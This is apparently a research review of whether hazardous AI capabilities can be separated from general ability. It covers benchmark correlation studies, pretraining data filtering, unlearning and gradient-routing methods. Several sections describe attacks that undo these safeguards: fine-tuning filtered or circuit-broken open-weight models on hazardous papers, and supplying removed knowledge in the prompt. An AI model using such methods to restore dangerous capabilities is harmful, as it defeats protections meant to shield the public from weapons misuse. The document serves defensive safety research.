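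Epoch had to fix problems with the benchmarks before combining them. Not every flaw in ExploitGym can be exploited in the required way, so Epoch set the highest achievable score at 65% of the total and checked that any figure from 50% upwards gave similar results. Several older tests were nearly saturated, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them.

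Epoch then fitted a straight line to the progress of the best models since early 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of this trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The Mythos Preview figure is for the version Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. An earlier version was about level with GPT-5.5, which is one reason some people had thought the two models were equally good at hacking.

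The 7 months measure how far the models were ahead of the earlier trend in cyber scores. A model that was 7 months ahead of trend in everything would produce the same result, so this doesn't prove that cyber ability can advance separately from general ability. To show that it had, Epoch would have to compare each model's lead on the cyber index with its lead on the general one, ideally for models released at about the same time. The result does show that progress in a dangerous domain can jump, so a developer who extrapolates from the last few models may underestimate the next one. Both companies' models were ahead, which suggests that something broader than one company's choices was involved, although two models are too few to be sure.

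There is some evidence that, within cybersecurity, the ability to find flaws is partly separate from the ability to exploit them. Epoch found that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploit development but couldn't say how much better it was at finding flaws, because there was no unsaturated benchmark for that. Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A single cyber score would hide this difference, just as a general score can hide a difference between cyber ability and other abilities.

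### Disputes over what the general factor is

Psychologists have argued about a similar factor in people for over a century. Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general intelligence as the cause. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the pattern would also appear if each test drew on many small abilities and different tests happened to share some. Others have since suggested that abilities start out separate and help one another develop. Krakauer applies this debate to AI and warns that a statistical factor may summarise scores without causing them.

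Thomson's version matters most for separating capabilities. A coding test and a hacking test might correlate only because both draw on ordinary programming skills, which a developer has to keep. The correlation doesn't show whether hacking also requires other knowledge, or whether removing that knowledge would be enough to prevent hacking.

Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models specialised in reasoning. The first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, and he says the data can't confirm the change. Saturation could also have contributed, since a benchmark on which every model scores near the top has little variance to share with the others. I would not rely much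 on this result, but it is a reason not to assume that the factor's strength is fixed.

Another objection is that the factor mostly measures model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed scores from a large public leaderboard and found that both factor analysis and principal component analysis largely recovered each model's parameter count. His alternative treats size as affecting several capabilities, which in turn affect scores, with some measurement error. It removed the dominant factor and predicted results on unseen benchmarks more accurately. If he is right, a strong general factor mainly shows that bigger models are better at most things, and developers couldn't infer from it whether a big model has to be good at all of them.

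Using data on more than 4,000 open models, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) reach a different view in *AI Cartography*. They find a real and stable general factor that rises reliably with model size, but they also find that each benchmark measures something of its own. After they accounted for the general factor, instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow directions) did better on the part specific to an instruction-following test and worse on the part specific to a test of multi-step reasoning about stories. Developers' choices may therefore move some abilities in opposite directions. Neither ability is dangerous, and the study only observed existing models, so it can't rule out that other differences between the tuned models and the rest explain the result.

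Their results also suggest caution about small differences in rank. Only one of the models in the top 1% of the original leaderboard stayed there when the researchers ranked models by the general factor, although about 90% of them remained in the top 10%. Many of the 4,000 models were also modified copies of the same few base models, so they provide far fewer than 4,000 independent pieces of evidence.

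### Correlation across models and separation within one

The critics disagree about what causes the general factor, but their explanations lead to much the same forecast. Unless a developer acts to prevent it, a larger and more capable model will probably know more hazardous biology and be better at hacking than the last one. A developer who promises that a new model will be better at everything except the dangerous subjects needs a reason to expect that exception.

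We can't tell from the forecast whether such an exception is possible. These studies compare different models, and most developers train on overlapping web text and try to improve many abilities at once. Scores would then rise together even if the abilities didn't depend on each other. A weak correlation wouldn't prove that abilities are separable either, since a noisy or saturated test can make closely related abilities look unrelated.

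Scores on two tests can be highly correlated across models even when a developer has completely separated the two capabilities in one of them. Suppose 21 models rank in the same order on a general test and a test of hazardous knowledge. The developer of the best model then removes its hazardous knowledge without affecting anything else. That model drops from first to last on the second test, and every other model moves up one place. The squared differences in rank add up to 420, and the rank correlation is still 0.73, the same as Epoch's median. To find out what else a model loses when a dangerous subject is left out of its training, someone has to train it with and without that subject and compare the results.

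## Experiments that filter the training data

Three teams published comparisons of this kind in 2025 and 2026, and all three followed much the same procedure.

The researchers first decide what belongs in the forget set and the retain set. If virology is in the forget set, a model with no knowledge of virology counts as a success, even though a vaccine researcher would find it useless. The researchers then have to find the forget material in a corpus that may contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read. They label a sample, train a small classifier on it and run the classifier over everything else. They remove every document that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more of the forget material (higher recall), but a larger share of what is removed is harmless (lower precision).

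Next, researchers train one model on the filtered text and an otherwise identical one on the original text. Both need the same amount of text, since a model trained on less would probably do worse at everything. Finally, they run both models on both test sets. The models differ only in their training text, so the filter must have caused any difference in their scores that is too large to be chance.

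### Removing documents about hazardous biology

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford on *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They aimed to filter out the kind of knowledge that the WMDP biology questions test.

Their first filter used a list of 6,178 terms that a language model had extracted from papers on hazardous biology, and it flagged any document that contained at least two of them. A strict version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. A milder version did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it passed flagged documents to a classifier, which kept nearly half of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

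The list was broad and included terms as ordinary as "coronaviruses" and "interferon response". In tests on labelled documents, it flagged 98% of the hazardous ones, but between 42% and 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless, depending on the test set. The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little.

The researchers had to fix WMDP before they could use it to measure the effect. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original biology questions, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options together, and they calculate the probability it assigns to each answer separately. Guessing scores 25% on both versions. All figures in the table are percentages.

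| | Unfiltered | Mild filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Hazardous biology, options not shown | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 57.9 | 55.5 |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did little better than guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they still scored 9 or 10 points above chance, so filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's lead. Some of the remaining lead may reflect skill at answering multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge of biology.

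General ability held up well, especially with the mild filter. However, the test of harmless biology used high-school and college questions and left out virology, which overlapped too much with WMDP. A student would hardly notice the difference between these models, but the results are much weaker evidence of what a virologist would lose.

The unfiltered model was also weak. The researchers stopped training it once it passed 50% on the original WMDP biology questions, whereas the four open-weight models that Meta compared scored between 78% and 86%.

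### Putting the knowledge back

Filtering is most useful for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further. In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers imitated an attacker by fine-tuning their models on 305 million tokens of papers about hazardous biology. The WMDP questions were drawn from the same collection of papers, so this came close to training the models for the test. The filtered models improved but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one.

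Circuit breaking, which developers apply after pretraining, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. An unfiltered model protected this way did much worse, and a small amount of the same fine-tuning returned its score to what it was without the protection. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text undid the protection, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

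The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so computing power wouldn't stop many attackers. Finding suitable text is harder. Making the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. The researchers claim only that filtering resists tampering, and they don't expect it to stop someone with plenty of good data.

They also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false documents about biological threats, on the theory that a model trained on false information would be harder to retrain than one trained on none. Instead, the false documents often raised scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the model learned to exploit hints in the questions by training on text that resembled biology writing.

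An attacker can also skip training and paste the missing information into the prompt. To test this, the researchers used Claude to write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers in the forget set. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when it was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented it from using the abstract, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who fine-tuned the model before supplying the text.

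How much this weakness matters depends on who can get the text. *Deep Ignorance* argues that if a search tool can find it, so can the attacker, who then gains little from the model. That is true if finding the text is the hard part, but a novice who has the right paper and can't follow it would still gain something from a model that can explain it. Providers of closed models could use the same weakness by keeping sensitive material in a separate database and connecting it only for users they trust.

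### Anthropic's experiment with weapons text

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers tried to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each). They call this a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above guessing, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. Scores on general knowledge, code, prose, and ordinary chemistry and biology didn't drop significantly.

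The result shows that a filter can have a selective effect, but a small one. The model started so close to chance that it had little hazardous knowledge to lose, and it still kept two-thirds of its margin above chance. Stricter thresholds were available, but their main drawback was the loss of ordinary chemistry and biology.

The experiment also showed that a classifier's test scores can be misleading. The best classifier, which prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document, reached an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Running it on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team used a much smaller fine-tuned classifier that scored 0.94. They then added the prompted classifier as a second step, but the model trained on the resulting text did slightly better on the hazardous questions than the model trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues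 suspect that their test documents, which language models had written, were too different from real training text.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Both of these experiments discarded whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared this with removing individual tokens. They couldn't train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology, immunology and virology as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or non-medical genetics. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

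Medical text was spread thinly across the corpus, and only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only about half the tokens in those were medical. A document filter therefore removes about as much other text as medical text, and it leaves stray medical sentences in the documents it keeps.

Labelling individual tokens takes more work. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They found about 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker medical activity, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter". Doing this for the whole corpus would have taken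 too much compute, so they trained a small classifier on a labelled sample.

The researchers tried two ways of filtering the labelled tokens. In loss masking, the model still processes a medical token as context for later words, but training doesn't adjust the weights to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never processes it. Masking keeps sentences intact but may let the model learn something about medical words from their surroundings. Removal prevents that but leaves gaps in the text.

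To compare token and document filtering fairly, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models at a range of thresholds, filtering between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both methods reduced performance on medicine by the same amount, token filtering reduced performance on biology less. At 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens produced a compute slowdown of more than 7,000-fold on medical text, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering.

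Filtered models of that size scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Rathi and Radford report no noticeable loss on the retain benchmarks, but also report that token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology, the subject closest to the boundary between filtered and retained material. Filtering did not affect scores in sciences outside biology and medicine, in the humanities, or in other non-science subjects.

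The gap in knowledge is visible in the models' written answers. When Rathi and Radford asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food. A model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Its answer was fluent, and it had evidently learned how to answer questions about causes without learning anything about what causes botulism.

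### What a slowdown of 7,000 means

As a formula, with C_f for the filtered model's training compute and C_b for that of an unfiltered model with the same loss on the forget set,

compute slowdown = C_f / C_b.

The appendix to Rathi and Radford's paper gives the inverse of this ratio, but the headline figures use the version here. Suppose unfiltered models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute reach medical losses of 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0. If a filtered model trained with 100 units has a loss of 3.5, it matches the unfiltered 10-unit model, so the slowdown is 100 / 10 = 10. If its loss is 4.0, the slowdown is 100 / 1 = 100.

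Fairly modest differences in loss can produce very large slowdowns, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Researchers usually model this as a power law, in which loss is proportional to C^(−α), where C is compute and α is a small number. The slowdown is then (L_f / L_b)^(1/α), where L_f and L_b are the losses of filtered and unfiltered models trained with the same compute. With an illustrative α of 0.05, a loss 19% higher would give a slowdown of about 30, and a loss 56% higher would give about 7,000. Token filtering was clearly better than document filtering, but the size of its slowdown, more than 200 times as large, doesn't measure how much safer it made the model.

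The exact figure also seems to depend on extrapolation. In compute-optimal training, the amount of text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grows roughly with the square of the model's size. The largest model would then have used about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. An unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would therefore be smaller than any in the stated range.

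For both kinds of filtering, the slowdown grew with model size, so filtered models fell further behind in medicine as they got bigger. This is encouraging, because larger models might have made better use of whatever the filter missed. The fine-tuning results are less encouraging, because larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their pretraining compute, to recover their medical ability. Token removal was still harder to undo than the alternatives. At the largest size, an attacker needed 13 times as much medical text to undo it as to undo RMU, an unlearning method.

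### Whether an ignorant model can still refuse

A filtered model might be harder to control, because it may not recognise the requests it should refuse. Earlier studies found a similar problem with toxic language, which models were sometimes worse at avoiding when they had been trained on less of it. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that toxicity differs from scientific knowledge because a model can be abusive without any specific knowledge. Precise facts, by contrast, come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts.

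Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-removal model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused both kinds at similar rates. Their explanation is that a model can easily learn to tell words it was trained on from words it wasn't.

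As that explanation implies, small token-filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects but were much worse than an unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease. If a filter had removed both topics, a developer would have trouble getting the model to discuss one and refuse the other.

### Labelling errors

Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and the reference labels also contained mistakes. To measure the effect of worse labels, they randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, and each further increase did less additional harm.

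A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removal. This removes almost all the forget material along with a lot of the retain material, but a large enough model can still learn the retained subjects from what is left. However, a model of any given size will be worse at everything. That could be a serious objection for frontier developers, who spend heavily for small improvements.

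A classifier's mistakes are also unlikely to be random. One trained on scientific papers might consistently miss the same information in forum posts or lecture notes. *Deep Ignorance* tried to prevent this by training its classifier on papers rewritten as lectures, articles and exam questions. An average error rate also counts every mistake equally, but in a weapons domain, missing one clear description of a crucial step could matter more than misclassifying thousands of harmless sentences about the same pathogen.

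Rathi and Radford got their labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training. A company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data, though it may not need one if recognising a subject is easier than mastering it.

Filtering also has to start early. In one set of runs, Rathi and Radford began loss masking only after 40% of training, and the slowdown was about ten times smaller than with masking from the start. A company that discovers a gap in its filter halfway through a long training run can't fully make up for it by filtering the remaining data.

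### From small models to frontier ones

These experiments show that filtering can leave a model without knowledge of a subject while preserving most of its other abilities. This rules out the strongest version of the entanglement claim, that a model good at general subjects must also be good at the removed one. However, the models were small, and the successful filters removed broad subjects.

A filter's breadth matters because a developer would like to remove only a small amount of weapons knowledge and keep the rest of virology. Rathi and Radford removed all of clinical medicine, including virology. The term list in *Deep Ignorance* matched large amounts of ordinary biology. Chen and colleagues targeted weapons content specifically and got the smallest effect, though their model's low starting score makes the comparison rough. There is good evidence that a developer can remove a whole field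 and keep neighbouring ones, but much weaker evidence that it can remove only the dangerous part of a field.

Medicine may be easier or harder to filter than weapons knowledge. Its distinctive vocabulary and well-labelled literature help a classifier, but it is so common on the web that a filter has far more to catch. Weapons knowledge is rarer, but it shares its vocabulary with legitimate research. Rathi and Radford also warn that the features they used to label medical tokens might not exist for more difficult subjects.

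All three teams mainly tested knowledge. A classifier that recognises medical text finds passages about medicine, which aren't necessarily the passages that make a model good at medicine. Skills such as diagnosing a failed experiment or planning a long project may come from text on many other subjects. The results therefore carry over poorly to cyberattacks and AI research, which depend more on skills than on facts.

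None of these models could search the web, use tools or reason at length before answering, as current frontier models do. The test with abstracts in the prompt suggests that a model with a search tool could recover much of what its filter removed, at least where the text is public. Rathi and Radford also say the trend might reverse, with sufficiently capable models learning a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses, but they did not train models large enough to test this.

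### What developers say about their own filters

By August 2025, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. According to *Deep Ignorance*, none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the effect. Stella Biderman, a co-author of the paper, told Fortune (2025) that companies avoid giving such details because of competition and copyright concerns. Rathi and Radford wrote in 2026 that most frontier developers use basic filtering as part of their safety work.

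According to a model card quoted in Fortune, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for its open-weight gpt-oss models, focusing particularly on hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Yet in Meta's tests, gpt-oss-120b almost matched the top score on WMDP biology and did best of the four models on practical virology. OpenAI may have removed narrower and more dangerous material than WMDP covers, and nobody outside the company can compare the model with an unfiltered version. Still, these results show that a model can score well on tests of a subject even when its developer reports filtering the training data.

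Anthropic has moved away from relying on data filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards there, said in 2026 that removing only very specific information had relatively little effect on the models' abilities in these areas. A substantial effect would probably have required removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would make the models much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred classifiers, which it can update when new attacks appear.

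Wei's account fits the published experiments, in which broad filters worked better than the narrow one. But he didn't say how much data Anthropic removed, how much capability the models lost or how large the models were. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the obstacle is fundamental or whether a more precise method, such as token filtering, would have worked better. His reasons also apply mainly to closed models, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifiers.

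Offering a filtered model to the public and a fuller one to trusted scientists may cost less than it first appears, because a developer needn't train both from scratch. Rathi and Radford suggest training the filtered model first and then teaching a copy of it the missing material. Their results indicate that this would be reasonably efficient for a developer that holds the removed data. An attacker trying the same thing would have to assemble the data first.

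## Experiments that confine or erase knowledge inside a model

Researchers have also tried letting a model learn dangerous material instead of filtering it out, and either removing the knowledge after training through unlearning or using gradient routing to confine it to part of the network during training.

### Disrupting a model's activity on hazardous text

Gradient ascent, the crudest unlearning method, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the text in the forget set less probable. On its own, it soon damages the model's other knowledge, so most methods add a second objective to preserve performance on the retain set.

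Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which comes from the team behind the WMDP questions, applies this idea to a model's internal activity. As a model reads a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. RMU keeps an unchanged copy of the model for comparison and adjusts the weights of a working copy to minimise

L = L_forget + α × L_retain.

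L_forget is the average of ‖h − c·u‖² over the tokens in the forget set, where h is the working copy's activations at a chosen layer, u is a random direction and c is a constant. L_retain is the average of ‖h − h₀‖² over the tokens in the retain set, where h₀ is the unchanged copy's activations for the same token. The constant α sets the weight of L_retain. Lowering L_forget pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a meaningless pattern that later layers can't use, while lowering L_retain keeps the activations on other text as they were.

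These goals conflict when hazardous and harmless text produce similar activations. Suppose a layer produced only two numbers, (2, 1) for a sentence about a dangerous experiment and (2, 1.1) for one about a vaccine trial. If the random target is (10, 10), the new weights have to move the dangerous sentence about 12 units away from the vaccine sentence, although the two started only 0.1 apart. A change that moves one tends to move the other. Real layers produce thousands of numbers, so the sentences can differ in more ways, but L_retain protects only text that resembles the retain set.

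### Harmful and harmless uses of one concept

Unlearning benchmarks usually check that a model has lost one set of facts and kept another. A method can pass even if it makes the model useless for a whole concept, as long as the questions that test retained knowledge are about something else. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) prevents this by pairing each harmful use of a concept with a harmless use of the same one. Its 2,583 pairs cover 68 concepts, including encryption, chemical synthesis and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access).

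They fine-tuned models on both halves of the pairs and then used four unlearning methods to remove the harmful half. Another language model scored answers to the harmful queries for harmfulness and answers to the harmless ones for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. Helpfulness minus harmfulness measures how well a model separates the two uses. The table gives some results for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta.

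| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Fine-tuned on both, then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuned on both, then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned on the harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent removed the harmful answers but left the model slightly less helpful than before any fine-tuning. RMU kept most of the helpfulness but left the model more than twice as harmful as it was originally. The other two methods both scored 0.24. The model in the last row did twice as well as RMU, so a model can evidently learn the harmless half without the harmful half. The shortfall is therefore a failure of the unlearning methods, not proof that the two uses can't be separated.

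RMU did better on larger models. Its difference score rose from 0.26 on the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to 0.53 on the 32-billion-parameter version. The model affected which concepts separated well more than the method did. Automation was among the three easiest concepts for three of the four methods on the smallest Qwen model, but among the three hardest for all four on Llama. A developer therefore can't assume that a subject removed cleanly from one model can be removed cleanly from another.

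ConceptGuard covers moderate harms such as fraud and disinformation and deliberately leaves out catastrophic ones such as bioterrorism. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones, so a method may have separated them partly by style. The models had also learned the harmful answers in a brief fine-tuning run just before the test, and knowledge picked up throughout pretraining may be more deeply embedded. On the other hand, Kale and Harris didn't tune the methods for each model, so the methods may work better than the results suggest.

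*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* calls the damage that unlearning does to neighbouring knowledge "concept bleeding" and proposes a way to reduce it. The method runs a model on harmless questions from the same field as the hazardous ones and finds the directions in which its activations vary most. It then allows only weight changes that have no effect along those directions. In the edited layers, 8% of the dimensions captured 95% of the variation on the harmless questions, leaving the other 92% free for unlearning.

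On one 4-billion-parameter model, this method cut compliance with harmful requests from 22.5% to 3.9% without reducing accuracy on the matched harmless questions. On another model of the same size, compliance fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. A version that edits the weights directly, without training, lowered scores on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 38.4% to 31.5% on one model and from 41.1% to 39.1% on another. Random guessing scores 25%. The mathematical guarantee covers only activity that resembles the chosen harmless questions, so it does not extend to a biologist's question that is quite different from them. These results come from one author's tests on small models.

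Modest retraining often restores knowledge that unlearning seemed to erase, which suggests that many of these methods hide knowledge rather than remove it.

*Mark, Don't Erase* raises a different objection, that an unlearned model may answer hazardous questions wrongly instead of refusing them, and a wrong answer can still contain something useful to an attacker. It proposes instead inserting a special marker before hazardous sentences during further pretraining, so that the model learns to distinguish them and refuse. The knowledge stays in the model, so this method controls behaviour but gives little protection once anyone can retrain the weights.

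### How gradient routing works

In each ordinary training step, the model predicts the tokens in a batch of text, and the training program measures the error. The program then calculates a gradient for every weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly, and adjusts every weight to reduce the error. Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing in 2024. Their forum post, *Gradient routing: masking gradients to localize computation*, describes it as a way to control which parts of a network learn from which data. The program does this by multiplying gradients by chosen numbers, often zero, before it updates the weights.

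Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which has these steps:

1. Before training, the developer marks a small part of the network for the forget set.
2. The developer labels some text as forget material and some as retain material, and leaves uncertain text unlabelled.
3. On forget text, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the marked weights learn from the error.
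4. On retain text, the program switches the marked weights off, so the ordinary weights learn to manage without them.
5. On unlabelled text, all the weights learn as usual.
6. After training, the developer sets the marked weights to zero.

A toy model with two weights shows the effect. The model must predict the number 10 by adding an ordinary weight g to a marked weight m, both of which start at 0. In ordinary training, both weights get the same gradient and end up at 5, so the model still predicts 5 after m is deleted. Routing updates only m, which rises to 10 while g stays at 0, so the model predicts 0 after m is deleted. If the model later trains on an unlabelled copy of the same example before m is deleted, it already predicts 10, so there is no error and g stays at 0.

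Cloud and colleagues call this tolerance of missing labels "absorption". Shilov and colleagues found that, in a trained SGTM model, forget text mainly updated the marked weights even when nothing restricted the updates to them. Filtering lacks this tolerance, because a model learns from every document the filter misses.

### Removing Spanish and biology with SGTM

Shilov and colleagues first tested SGTM on a 64-million-parameter model they trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. In each block of layers they marked one of the 32 attention heads, which relate tokens to one another, and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons, which process each token separately. They then hid the labels of a growing share of the Spanish stories to imitate a classifier that misses some of its targets.

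When they hid 20% of the labels, the model trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After they deleted the marked weights, it was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 tokens of it. By this measure, about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the ordinary weights, whereas the figure for filtering is 100% by definition. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, although even the largest of these models is tiny.

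SGTM made the model slightly worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, it predicted English about as well as a filtered model had 80% of the way through its training.

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They labelled articles with Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so the labels had natural errors, such as missing the biology in articles about medicine. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

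The SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model. In related subjects, it was better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the weakly filtered one. It had therefore learned some chemistry and medicine from articles that the strict filter removed, but less biology from those articles than the weakly filtered model had. On general subjects, SGTM needed roughly 5% or 6% more compute to match an ordinary model.

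Shilov and colleagues then measured how many steps of retraining on biology each model needed to reach the level of one trained on everything. The model unlearned with RMU needed 50 steps, the weakly filtered model 325, and the strictly filtered and SGTM models 350 each. Some of SGTM's resistance to retraining may come from its being a slightly weaker model overall. When they retrained a weakly filtered model that was equally weak in general, its run converged with SGTM's in the later stages.

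### Removable modules for several subjects

SGTM gives a developer two versions of a model, one with the marked weights and one without. But a biosecurity laboratory and a software security company would each need a different version. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. They developed their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), at AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic.

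GRAM adds neurons to the feed-forward part of every layer and divides them into modules, one for each dual-use subject. The main experiments used four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, each a tenth as wide as the layer's ordinary feed-forward part. When the model trains on virology text, the general weights and the virology module both contribute to the prediction, and the virology module always learns from the error. On general text, the program sometimes also switches on a random module, so that the model works properly whether its modules are on or off.

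Anthropic's summary describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns from dual-use text, but in the main experiments they were frozen for only about half of the dual-use batches, a proportion the developer can adjust. In tests on children's stories, freezing the general weights every time gave the cleanest removal but made the model somewhat worse at both general text and the subjects it was meant to keep. Never freezing them had the opposite effect.

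One of Roland and colleagues' test sentences says that dormant herpes simplex virus 1 expresses a single viral RNA and no viral protein. They used it only for testing, but if a similar sentence were in the training text, the model would read as far as "expression of one" and have to predict the next word, "viral". The general weights and the virology module would be active, and the other three modules would be off. If the model gave "viral" too low a probability, training would adjust the virology module to raise that probability. In about half of the batches, training would adjust the general weights too.

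When the developer deletes the virology module after training, the model predicts the ordinary words in the test sentence about as well as a model trained on everything, but it does much worse on specialised words such as "latency", "expression" and "viral". Restoring the module removes nearly all the extra error on those words. Roland and colleagues chose their sentences to illustrate the effect. They saw the same pattern with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to guess almost at random on the forget set. These results show which words the model gets worse at predicting, but not whether an attacker could restore that ability.

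### GRAM compared with filtering

Roland and colleagues measured performance with a compute ratio. They found the point in the training of an ordinary, unfiltered model at which its loss matched the tested model's, and divided the compute used up to that point by the compute for the whole run. A ratio of 1 means the two models are equally good, and a ratio of 0.5 means the tested model is only as good as the ordinary one was halfway through training. The ratio is roughly the inverse of the compute slowdown used to evaluate filtering, so a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a slowdown of 2.

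They compared GRAM with filtering, MaxEnt and a method they call FT-LoRA. FT-LoRA trains a model on filtered text, freezes it and then trains a small add-on, called an adapter, for each subject the filter removed. The developer can attach the adapters or leave them off. The table gives compute ratios for small models trained on children's stories on 48 topics, four of which were removable. The last column shows the removed topics after a limited attempt to restore them by fine-tuning.

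| Method | General text | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| FT-LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM and filtering have nearly identical results in every column. FT-LoRA appears to remove more knowledge, but it also does worse on general text. MaxEnt looked reasonable until fine-tuning brought performance on the removed topics almost back to normal.

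A model that had never seen the removed topics also scored a ratio of about 0.77 on them. The ratio is that high because predicting a story about aliens mostly takes ordinary English, which the model learns from all the other stories. The missing knowledge is easier to see in what the models write. One prompt opened a story with a boy hearing a strange whirring outside his home. The ordinary model continued with a spaceship and an alien, while the GRAM model, with its alien module deleted, wrote about tiny robots working in the fields.

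The more realistic experiment trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of the four dual-use subjects. GRAM and FT-LoRA again performed close to filtering on general text, on the subjects to be kept and on the subjects to be removed, and they resisted fine-tuning about as well. Fine-tuning mostly reversed the effects of MaxEnt. As in the filtering experiments, however, even the unfiltered model had little dual-use knowledge to remove. A model trained on 40 million tokens of virology papers is far from an expert, so these results show where a model stores a modest amount of knowledge but can't show what happens to real expertise.

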